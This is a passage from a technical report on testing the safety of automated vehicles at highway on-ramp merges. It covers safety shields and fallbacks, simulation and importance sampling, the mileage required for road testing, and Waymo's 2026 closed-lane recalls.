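In traffic like that used for training, the policy alone crashed in 0.2% to 0.8% of 4,000 episodes per setting, and the combination never did. In the heaviest traffic, the combination was also smoother than the planner alone and about a second faster. The benefit was much larger in unfamiliar traffic:

| Traffic in training | Traffic in test | Policy alone | Combined |
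|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s, 1.8 to 2.6 s apart | 7 m/s, 1.2 to 2.0 s apart | 21.2% | 0.175% |
| 7 m/s, 1.8 to 2.6 s apart | 7 m/s, 2.4 to 3.2 s apart | 1.025% | 0.05% |
| 11 m/s, 1.2 to 2.0 s apart | 7 m/s, 1.2 to 2.0 s apart | 85.1% | 0% |
| 11 m/s, 1.2 to 2.0 s apart | 15 m/s, 1.2 to 2.0 s apart | 18.8% | 0% |

The planner never crashed when it drove the whole merge. The nine crashes behind the two non-zero figures therefore probably began with the policy putting the vehicle in a situation where the planner could not prevent a crash, because the planner's forecast of the other drivers was imperfect.

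A conventional planner isn't necessarily safe either. Chen and colleagues also tested model predictive control, and it crashed in 40% of their hardest merges. They attribute the crashes to differences between the planner's model and the simulator, which grew with the number of vehicles. Lubars and colleagues chose their planner's settings from hundreds of combinations, partly because the planner merged every time in their simulator with those settings. They also gave it perfect measurements of every car within 125 m.

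### A merge near the end of the lane

Suppose a merging car is travelling at 25 m/s beside mainline traffic at 30 m/s, and its shield checks the RSS distance five times a second. With 100 m of lane left, the policy selects a merge 60 m ahead of a mainline car. The RSS distance for these speeds is 120 m, so the shield blocks the merge.

If the car had merged and accelerated at 2 m/s², it would have matched the traffic's speed after 2.5 s, still 54 m ahead of the car behind. At 30 m/s that is a gap of 1.8 s, an ordinary following distance. The shield blocked the merge because the merging car might have had to brake hard, which is rare.

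Stopping from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 78 m, and the car covers another 5 m between checks. Less than a second after the refusal, less than 83 m of lane remains, and from then on braking is the only action the shield can verify. The car stops at the end of the lane about six seconds later.

This fallback satisfies the shield's rules, but it creates new risks:

- A driver following 20 m behind on the ramp, who takes one second to react and also brakes at 4 m/s², hits the car with a speed difference of 4 m/s (14 km/h).
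- If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the car reaches the end of the lane at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h).
- To rejoin traffic, the stopped car needs the 7.5 s gap calculated earlier.

If *q* vehicles pass per second at random, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is

(e^(qT) − qT − 1)/q

At one vehicle every two seconds, this comes to about 75 s, during which every vehicle leaving the ramp has to stop behind the car or go around it.

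Published fallbacks don't solve this problem. Wang and Althoff's shield makes the following driver responsible for keeping a safe distance behind the car in its current lane. Their emergency planner brakes fully if the vehicle ahead is too close and accelerates fully otherwise. On a ramp, full braking can strand the car, and full acceleration can send it towards the end of the lane. Fan and colleagues' fallback just brakes at 3 m/s² when a check fails.

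A better fallback would have to leave the car room to merge or stop. Engineers could make the shield require a usable gap much earlier, while the car can still slow down and merge behind a vehicle. They could also count a paved shoulder beyond the lane as stopping room, but the shoulder would then have to be present and empty every time the car needed it.

### How often a shield intervenes, and what the policy learns

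A shield that frequently intervenes does much of the driving itself. In Bombarda and colleagues' tests, the shield changed between 15% and 63% of the policy's decisions. Their strictest rule assumed that the vehicle ahead might be stationary and that the car was at top speed. Under this rule, the ordinary policy covered 80 m in 100 s, compared with 970 m unshielded. The shield slowed the car until the vehicle ahead was out of range, then stopped intervening, and the policy itself brought the car to a halt.

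On a ramp, the same caution leads to failed merges. In the dense traffic described earlier, about 3% of gaps met the RSS distances, and a car at 22 m/s passed at most three gaps before its lane ended. It would find an acceptable gap in about 9% of attempts and use the fallback in the rest, so the fallback's safety would matter more than the policy's.

Training with the shield changes what the policy learns. Wang and Althoff's policy learned faster with it, because their unshielded car crashed or left the road in nearly every early episode. But if the policy receives no penalty when the shield corrects a dangerous proposal, training does little to discourage such proposals. Krasowski and colleagues found that subtracting reward for each intervention improved training. Chen and colleagues recorded the shield's substituted action, so their policy learned from what the car actually did.

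Adding a shield only after training has the opposite problem. Lubars and colleagues found that their supervisor sometimes pushed the policy into situations it had never encountered, where it might sit still or drive inefficiently. Partly for this reason, they let the planner take over when its plan was clearly better. Testing the policy alone therefore gives little evidence of how the shielded car will behave, so engineers need to test the policy and shield together.

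### Detecting unfamiliar traffic

Another kind of monitor checks whether the situation resembles the training data. Lubars and colleagues suggest one that would detect the type of traffic and hand the merge to the planner when the combined system could not guarantee safety.

Their figures show how hard it could be for a monitor to detect unfamiliar traffic in time. The policy that crashed in 21.2% of unfamiliar merges had trained with cars 1.8 to 2.6 s apart and was tested with cars 1.2 to 2.0 s apart. A quarter of the new gaps fell within the training range, so a single gap might look normal. Four gaps in a row would all fall within that range only once in 256 times, but a monitor needs time to observe them.

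Even a monitor with low error rates can make many errors across a fleet. Suppose one merge in 1,000 involves unfamiliar traffic, and a monitor detects 95% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary merges. In a fleet making 500,000 merges a week, it would catch 475 of the 500 unfamiliar cases and miss 25. It would also raise 24,975 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

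Each alarm triggers the fallback, which has risks of its own. If the policy crashes in 21.2% of unfamiliar merges and never in familiar ones, the monitor prevents about 101 crashes a week. To reduce crashes overall, the 25,450 uses of the fallback must cause fewer than that, so the fallback's crash rate has to be below 0.4%. Stopping at the end of the lane might not meet this target.

A false-alarm rate of 5% per merge is also demanding. If a merge involves 50 decisions and errors are independent, the monitor can raise a false alarm on only about one decision in 1,000.

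### Safety layers around end-to-end networks

Some driving systems use one large network to turn camera images directly into steering and speed. These networks are far too large for current tools to verify over a useful range of driving situations, so developers look to separate safety layers. Fan and colleagues cite large driving models as a reason for their fast reachability check, because the models' decisions can become unpredictable in situations outside their training.

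*ADReFT* (2025) proposes a learned layer for complete driving systems. The layer is trained on failed tests to recognise dangerous states and generate corrections. The paper argues that existing repair methods, which rely on fixed rules or training datasets, adapt poorly and are often too conservative. A learned layer may intervene more sensibly, but its corrections lack the guarantee that a simple, verified fallback can offer. Researchers are also still proposing new Simplex designs, such as the cooperative form of runtime assurance in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026).

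A shield checks only the large network's output, so using one doesn't require analyzing how the network works. But the shield needs the positions of the other vehicles, which a network that goes straight from images to steering may not produce. The safety layer then needs its own perception, which can be as hard to verify as the policy.

Sharing sensors between the driving network and the safety layer would undermine the protection. Suppose each misses a mainline car in one merge out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in 100 million merges, or about once in four years for a fleet making 500,000 merges a week. If they use the same camera and half of each one's errors come from glare that affects both, they both miss the car once in 20,000 merges, or 25 times a week.

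The shield must also determine whether a slight left steering command is a correction within the lane or the start of a merge, even though the command covers only the next fraction of a second. It can assume that the fallback immediately follows the command and check the two together. But once the car is halfway across the line, braking may put it in the path of the mainline car behind, so the fallback must include a verified way to finish the lane change or return to the ramp.

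## What can simulation establish, and what does it miss?

Simulation can reveal faults in a merge policy, show whether a new version is better than an old one, and estimate how often the policy would crash in a given model of traffic, but it can't show that the model matches traffic on a real highway. Simulating a large number of random merges is also not enough, because dangerous merges are rare.

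### From a described merge to a test run

Engineers usually organise these tests by scenario. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces the approach to the PEGASUS project, which described scenarios at four levels of detail. A merge might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional (words) | A car merges between two mainline cars, and the rear driver may not yield |
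| Abstract (formal language) | The same events and their order, in a form that a computer can process |
| Logical (ranges) | Merging car at 20–30 m/s, mainline at 25–35 m/s, front and rear cars each 20–120 m away, rear driver responds in 0.5–2 s |
| Concrete (one test run) | 24 m/s, 31 m/s, 60 m, 48 m, 1.4 s |

The logical scenario has five quantities. Ten values of each give 100,000 concrete tests, and three types of rear driver (one who yields, one who holds speed and one who closes the gap) raise the total to 300,000. At 11.5 s per merge, these tests take 40 days of simulated driving. Two more cars, each with its own speed and position, would multiply the number of tests by 10,000 and bring the simulated driving to about 1,100 years.

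Another car on the ramp adds more cases to test. *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* (2024) reports that some human drivers at German on-ramps tend to merge near the start of the extra lane, some in the middle and some at the end. A policy following another car down the ramp would have to handle all three behaviors.

### What "coverage" can mean

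Nobody can run every combination of conditions, so test reports often state how much the tests covered. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, of situations inside and outside the vehicle, and of requirements. A single merge exercises the requirement "never collide", so it could count as full coverage of that requirement while covering almost none of the situations. A grid of tests also leaves gaps between the tested values. For example, tests at distances of 40 m, 50 m and so on will miss a fault that appears only between 43 and 48 m.

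In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) convert test coverage into a confidence level. They assume that a vehicle that passes one test would probably pass similar ones, and they space tests more closely in riskier situations. For a car cutting in ahead, they measure risk by the braking needed to avoid a crash. They exclude trivial cases and those in which no vehicle could avoid a crash.

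In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to set the ranges, then chose 36 test cases and ran each three times. Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, passed all 36 cases but only 6 of the 14 skills tested. It collided in 6.67% of cases when joining a roundabout with traffic already on it, the closest equivalent to an on-ramp merge.

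The confidence level depends heavily on what is assumed about cases similar to those tested. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues assume there is zero probability of a hidden failure close to a passed test. That assumption is hard to justify for a neural network. Prebet and colleagues' first network had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary runs, but a verifier found thousands of regions where the network chose an unsafe action.

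A difficult test must also be one the vehicle could pass. A car approaching the merging point at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, so a test that starts 40 m away is fair only if the car can merge safely. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) calculate starting positions from which a safe response exists, even with a priority vehicle approaching at the speed limit and a stationary vehicle beyond the merging point. Any crash is then the autopilot's fault. All four autopilots had safety problems in these tests, which included merges onto a main road. Their scores on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark, did not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

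### Searching for failures

In falsification, engineers search the ranges for a counterexample instead of covering them evenly. The search needs a score for how close each run came to breaking the specification. If the rule is "always stay at least 2 m from other vehicles", the score can be the smallest distance during the run minus 2 m. A merge whose smallest distance is 7 m scores 5, one whose smallest distance is 2.5 m scores 0.5, and any run with a negative score is a counterexample.

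*Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Nair and Althoff, uses the cross-entropy method to search for failures. For a merge, the method might simulate 100 random cases, keep the ten with the lowest scores, draw the next 100 from a distribution fitted to those ten, and repeat. Wang and colleagues applied it to automatic braking and adaptive cruise control, where the search chose the starting state and the accelerations of the car in front. They then trained the policies on the failures. In tests, these policies broke the safety rules less often than policies trained without an adversary.

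Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second program controls the surroundings and earns reward for causing a failure, but loses reward for unlikely behaviour. It therefore favours a mainline driver who reacts a little late over one who swerves for no reason. Without a penalty like this, a search tends to find crashes that no driver could avoid. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to cause a car to crash by controlling the eight vehicles nearest to it. In one of the crashes, three vehicles boxed the car in.

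A search for crashes does not give a failure rate, because it deliberately chooses dangerous merges. If it finds 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 5% measures how well the search works. A search that finds no crashes is also weak evidence of safety, because it can miss some. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) tested Baidu's Apollo driving system with an improved search that covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, far more than random testing did, but still missed about one in six.

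### Estimating a rate

To estimate a rate, engineers have to draw merges at random, with each kind as common as it is in traffic. Statistical model checking does this for any rule written in temporal logic: a program runs the model many times and estimates the probability that the rule holds. A standard formula gives a sufficient number of runs *n* for an estimate within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most δ of being further off:

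n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

About 1.8 million independent simulation runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) uses statistical model checking to analyse how well a highway driving agent withstands disturbances, and discusses applying the method to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

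A crash rate of one in 50,000 is only 0.002%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points would be useless. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for this. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the correction. Each simulated merge *x* gets a weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all the merges that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of merges.

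Suppose a mainline driver speeds up to close the gap in one merge in 1,000. The policy crashes in 2% of those merges and in no others, so its true crash rate is one in 50,000. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 merges would most likely contain no crash. Engineers therefore make the driver close the gap in half of the test merges.

| | Driver closes the gap | Driver does not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real merges | 0.1% | 99.9% |
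| Share of test merges | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Expected crashes in 10,000 test merges | 100 | 0 |

The test produced 100 crashes in 10,000 merges, a raw crash rate of 1%. Weighting each crash by 0.002 gives a rate of 0.00002, or one in 50,000, which is the correct rate. An ordinary simulation would need five million merges to produce 100 crashes, 500 times as many merges as this test.

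The method works less well if the policy also fails where nobody expected it to. If the policy also crashes in one of every 100,000 merges in which the driver does not close the gap, the true crash rate is about 50% higher. But a test with 5,000 such merges has a 95% chance of containing none of these crashes, which leaves the estimate at about one in 50,000. In the other 5% of tests, a single crash with its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate about elevenfold. The estimate is right on average over many tests but too low in nearly every one.

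### Faster testing since 2023

Real traffic makes the weights harder to control, because every decision by every vehicle contributes a factor to W. If the test changed many probabilities at once, a few runs would have enormous weights and dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) left most of the traffic's behaviour unchanged, but at critical moments a trained network set the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a dangerous manoeuvre. They trained this network only on the moments when a crash was possible, which were well under 1% of all time steps, and called the method dense reinforcement learning.

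On a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in 0.32% of 400 m test drives, about 20,000 times its rate in normal traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the normal rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per drive. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million otherwise needed. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car running Autoware among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

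Later work has built on this approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the test traffic to the vehicle under test. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a car-following system's supposedly safe starting positions assume that the car brakes at 8 m/s², but it brakes at only 3 m/s². The failures lie in a thin region that random tests rarely hit. Running ten times as many tests cut the error nearly tenfold with importance sampling, but only about threefold with random tests.

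In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a full assessment of Autoware.Universe on simulated urban roads. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. Measuring the crash rate of a policy closer to human performance would take far more testing, because crashes would be rarer.

Liu and colleagues also use a model of human driving as a substitute for the vehicle under test when they choose dangerous manoeuvres, predicting which ones are likely to cause a crash. A learned policy may fail in situations that a human would handle easily, and the test would not make those situations more common, which is the problem in the second part of the example above.

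### Does simulated traffic behave like real traffic?

All these rates depend on P(x), the probability of each merge in real traffic. Replaying recordings is one way to get realistic traffic, but recorded vehicles can't react to the policy. Suppose a mainline driver in a recording slowed from 30 to 26 m/s to let someone in. The replayed car will slow down at the same point even if the policy merges aggressively, so the policy gets a gap that its own behavior didn't create. In another recording, the driver had no reason to slow down and stayed at 30 m/s. If the policy merges 25 m ahead of that car at 25 m/s and holds its speed, the replayed car will hit it five seconds later, although almost any real driver would have braked.

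Formula-driven vehicles react only in limited ways. A vehicle using the intelligent driver model ignores a merging car until it counts as the vehicle ahead, then may brake harder and sooner than a person could. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) compared driver models on recorded highway merges. Vehicles using the plain formula collided because it does not account for merging, while those using a version with settings fitted to individual drivers had no collisions. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025), a review, concludes that the model's use in cooperative merging is not rigorously grounded in behaviour.

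Real mainline drivers can also move over to make room. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (2024) notes that researchers have seldom studied this reaction. To model it, the team surveyed 50,000 US on-ramps, chose eight representative sites and recorded merges there with roadside lidar.

Neural networks trained on recordings can imitate a wider range of behaviour. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the three kinds of traffic in eight-second simulations based on real driving scenes. The first column shows how much the distribution of times to collision differs from that in the recordings.

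| Traffic | Difference from recordings | Diversity of paths | Collisions with the tested car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | – | 0.988 | 1.53% |
| Intelligent driver model | 0.0615 | 0.841 | 2.33% |
| Learned | 0.0149 | 0.987 | 1.45% |

Learned traffic was much closer to the recordings, but its vehicles registered as off the road in 4.79% of cases. The recorded vehicles did so in 4.36%, which suggests that most of these apparent departures come from errors in the maps or the measurement.

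Learned models also tend to become less accurate as a simulation runs, because each small error becomes part of the input for the next step. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) tested this with data from Waymo, a robotaxi company. Over 60 seconds, learned traffic drifted into collisions, off-road driving and wrong lanes, while SUMO, the formula-based simulator that Pan and Ibork's teams used, remained stable. SUMO scored 0.653 for realism in the standard eight-second test, which is shorter than an 11.5-second merge.

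### What the recordings contain

Good recordings of merges exist. The exiD data set contains drone recordings of seven motorway entrances and exits in Germany. According to *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (2023), it covers 69,172 vehicles in more than 16 hours of recordings and includes detailed maps. Each site is about 420 m long, according to *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), so a car at 30 m/s is in view for about 14 seconds. The same paper describes a sister data set, highD, that covers only straight sections without ramps, so a traffic model fitted to highD alone would contain no on-ramp merges. *Act to Reason* (2021) uses an older US recording of an on-ramp on Interstate 80.

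These data sets show how people usually merge but are too small to show how often they crash. Even if all 69,172 vehicles in exiD had merged without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be about one in 23,000 merges. At that rate, a fleet making 500,000 merges a week would have about 22 crashes a week.

Simulations therefore need another source of rare mistakes. Liu and colleagues make each simulated human driver occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles, and adjust how often this happens until the simulated crashes resemble the official statistics. The simulated drivers then crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because of this tuning, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Predicting the crash rate at a junction not used in the tuning would be a stronger test.

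A simulation can match the real number of crashes but be unrealistic in how they happen. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), drivers made an emergency response in 22% of simulated crashes and 32% of real ones. When the simulation didn't use data from real crashes, the figure was 12%. During a merge, an emergency response by the driver behind can keep a mistake from becoming a collision.

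### From the simulator to the vehicle

Many merge simulators give the policy exact positions and carry out its commands at once. A real car has to estimate how fast the vehicle behind is approaching. If it uses lidar position readings with a typical error of 0.2 m, two readings taken a tenth of a second apart give a typical speed error of 2.8 m/s. Readings a second apart reduce the error to 0.28 m/s, but they give the average speed over that second, which is half a second out of date. If the other driver is accelerating at 2 m/s², the estimate is 1 m/s too low.

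Delays in the vehicle add to this. If the brakes respond 0.3 s after the command, a car at 25 m/s travels another 7.5 m before it begins to slow down.

Tyres share their grip between steering and braking. If they can provide 8 m/s² in total and a quick lane change uses 3 m/s² sideways, 7.4 m/s² remains for braking (√(8² − 3²)). On a slippery road where the total is 4 m/s², the same lane change leaves only 2.6 m/s². A simulator that treats steering and braking separately would allow the full 4 m/s² for braking, and would miss crashes in which the car has to brake halfway through its lane change.

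Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured such differences with a small robot car and a matching simulator. They tested two driving systems on a track with obstacles. One had separate modules for perception, planning and control, and the other was a single network that turned camera images into driving commands.

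| System and test | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator was therefore too forgiving in some tests and too harsh in others. When the modular system was given the obstacles' exact positions, it passed all eight runs in both settings, so its real failures came from perception. The simulator also underestimated the car's braking distance by 12%. With the same error, a highway car predicted to stop in 78 m would need 89 m, although the error for a highway car may be larger or smaller than it was for the small robot.

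Mixing real and simulated parts can help. When the real car drove with virtual obstacles added to its real sensor data, the number of failures matched reality in all three tests. Feng and colleagues similarly combined a real car with virtual traffic in their track tests. Liu and colleagues later ran track tests that bypassed perception by giving the car the exact positions of the other vehicles, so the tests checked its motion and decisions but not its sensing.

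### Testing the simulator

Engineers can judge a simulator by repeating the same test in simulation and in reality, by comparing overall patterns such as speeds and following distances, or by checking parts such as the brakes or lidar separately. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, of which 132 compared simulated results directly with real ones. Only 61 reported measurements of more than one of sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. The review adds that even measuring several of these does not show which differences change the result of a test.

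For a merge policy, the most relevant check on a simulator is whether it agrees with reality on which merges succeed, with similar gaps and similar braking by other vehicles. An unrealistic camera image may not affect a merge, but a small error in braking can turn a near miss into a crash. The check requires many pairs of simulated and real tests. If the results agree in all of eight pairs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement is still 31%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would require 59 pairs without a mismatch. Most of these should be difficult merges, because almost any simulator will correctly predict the outcome of an easy one.

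Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, explained that a simulator suitable for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. They also regarded realism as an unsolved problem throughout the testing process.

### Comparisons, faults and rates

It is easier to compare two versions of a policy in simulation than to estimate a crash rate, especially if both versions face exactly the same merges. Suppose that in 10,000 merges the old version crashes 40 times and the new one 25 times. If each version had faced different merges, two equally safe versions would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time. But suppose they faced the same merges and both crashed in 20 of them. Then only the old version crashed in 20 other merges, and only the new one crashed in 5. If the versions were equally safe, a split at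 least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

The comparison can still mislead if one version benefits more from the simulator's flaws. A version that forces its way into small gaps will look better among simulated drivers who always brake in time. *MDG* (2025) lists scores for several planners in recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the planner, and in traffic that does. A planner based on a neural network scored 89.87 in recorded traffic and 82.80 in reacting traffic, while one based on the intelligent driver model rose from 75.60 to 77.33. The neural network planner's lead therefore shrank from about 14 points to about 5.5.

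Simulation is most useful for finding faults, because engineers can examine each failure and decide whether it could happen on a road. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware.Universe could get stuck in a roundabout when another car edged in at a particular position. They reported this to the developers, who proposed a fix that solved the problem. The team also found that when Autoware.Universe had the right of way, it didn't slow down for an aggressive driver merging in front of it until that driver was already in its path. Some simulated failures will be false alarms, like those that Prebet and colleagues traced to coarse time steps, but checking them takes only engineering time.

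Of the results a simulation can produce, an absolute crash rate depends most on the accuracy of the model. If real mainline drivers close the gap five times as often as the importance-sampling example assumed, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. More simulation would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it, because how often drivers close the gap is an input to the simulation and has to come from observing real traffic.

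## How much does driving on real roads prove?

Road testing puts an automated vehicle among real drivers, with real sensors and brakes. It exposes frequent failures quickly, but showing that rare ones are absent takes a long time. The results apply mainly to the software and roads tested.

### From the track to paying passengers

Developers usually start on a closed track, where they can stage a dangerous merge and repeat it. The policy in the importance-sampling example crashes in 2% of merges in which a mainline driver closes the gap. If a track team staged this manoeuvre 149 times, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. On public roads, only one driver in 1,000 closes the gap, so developers would need about 150,000 merges for the same chance. At one merge every ten miles, that is 1.5 million miles. Track testing is far more efficient, but only for manoeuvres that the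 team thinks to stage.

Early tests on public roads use a safety driver, so the crash record partly reflects that person's skill. If the system alone would crash once every 100,000 miles and the safety driver prevents 99% of those crashes, a million supervised miles would pass without a crash about 90% of the time. The driver would have had to prevent about ten crashes over that distance. Engineers therefore have to work out what the car would have done without each takeover, usually in simulation, where the result depends on how the simulated drivers react. Merges are especially hard to assess because a careful safety driver takes over before anyone can tell whether the car would have found a gap.

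Driverless trials remove the safety driver, often with employees as passengers, before a public service opens. People still help the cars remotely, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, stresses in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Remote staff can guide a stopped car out of a closed road, but they could hardly intervene in time when a merge goes wrong within a second or two.

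Waymo's cars have been through these stages on freeways. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the company's predecessor at Google had a car that could navigate freeways under an employee's supervision by 2013. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix, after millions of freeway miles in cars and trucks with a specialist on board.

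### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. They used a US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their calculation is the 3/N bound from the simulated tests, solved for N. For 95% confidence, the fleet needs about 3/*p* miles without a death, where *p* is the probability of a death in any one mile. With *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, that is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mi/h would need about 12.5 years.

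One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, because it would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. So only a system much safer than a human driver is likely to pass.

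Measuring the death rate takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to test the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock used an average of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and at that rate 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough.

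Road-test evidence for a merge policy is best measured in merges. At one merge every ten miles, the 1.5 million collision-free merges calculated earlier would take 15 million miles of driving. Most of those miles would be lane keeping, which provides almost no evidence about merging.

### New software and new roads

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every ten weeks. Each version then covers 40 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human average. Reimer makes the same objection to Waymo's totals, because the vehicles and software keep changing and today's system may differ from the one that drove many of the miles.

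A software update can introduce a defect that earlier driving could not have revealed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. It covers only software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, that of 5 November 2025, so miles driven before August could not have exposed the fault. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether a later update, meant to repair the fault, had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

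Some miles driven before an update can still count as evidence, because most updates leave much of the system alone and engineers can replay old situations with the new version. But someone has to show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour in question, which is hard when that behaviour comes from a retrained neural network.

Total mileage also becomes weaker evidence, in a similar way, when the car moves to a new type of road. At 4 m/s² of braking, a car needs 21 m to stop from 13 m/s (47 km/h) and 113 m from 30 m/s. Suppose it recognises traffic cones only from 60 m away. Millions of city miles might never reveal this problem, because at city speeds the car can stop well before the cones, but on a freeway it would reach them at about 20 m/s (74 km/h).

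### Waymo opens its freeway service

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to some paying customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. It had spent more than a year testing with employees and their guests on board, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* adds that the tests used public roads, closed courses and simulation, and included transitions between freeways and surface streets, and therefore ramps.

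Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told reporters that full autonomy on freeways was "very easy to learn but very hard to master". The company also said that critical events are rarer on freeways. That is good for passengers but slows down testing. If a critical event happens every 10,000 miles in a city and every 100,000 miles on a freeway, a car must drive ten times as far on freeways to encounter the same number.

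Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks in 2026, although the company showed reporters videos of them coping with flooding, hydroplaning vehicles and animals on the road, all of which are much less ordinary.

### Two rounds of closed lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the spring incidents. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes recall report 26E-086 on the autumn incidents.

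| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix: cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving on 19 May, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight involving closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
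| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Filed a recall on 19 November |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. It says the cars may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better perception would not fix the second problem, because a car can detect the cones and still give them too little priority. The June software therefore changed both recognition and priorities, and slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in roadworks. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, though Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

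The November report lists incidents from 1 October onwards, more than three months after that restart. The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later.

By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles was preparing to act. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two episodes the department cited. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back the traffic behind it. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it.

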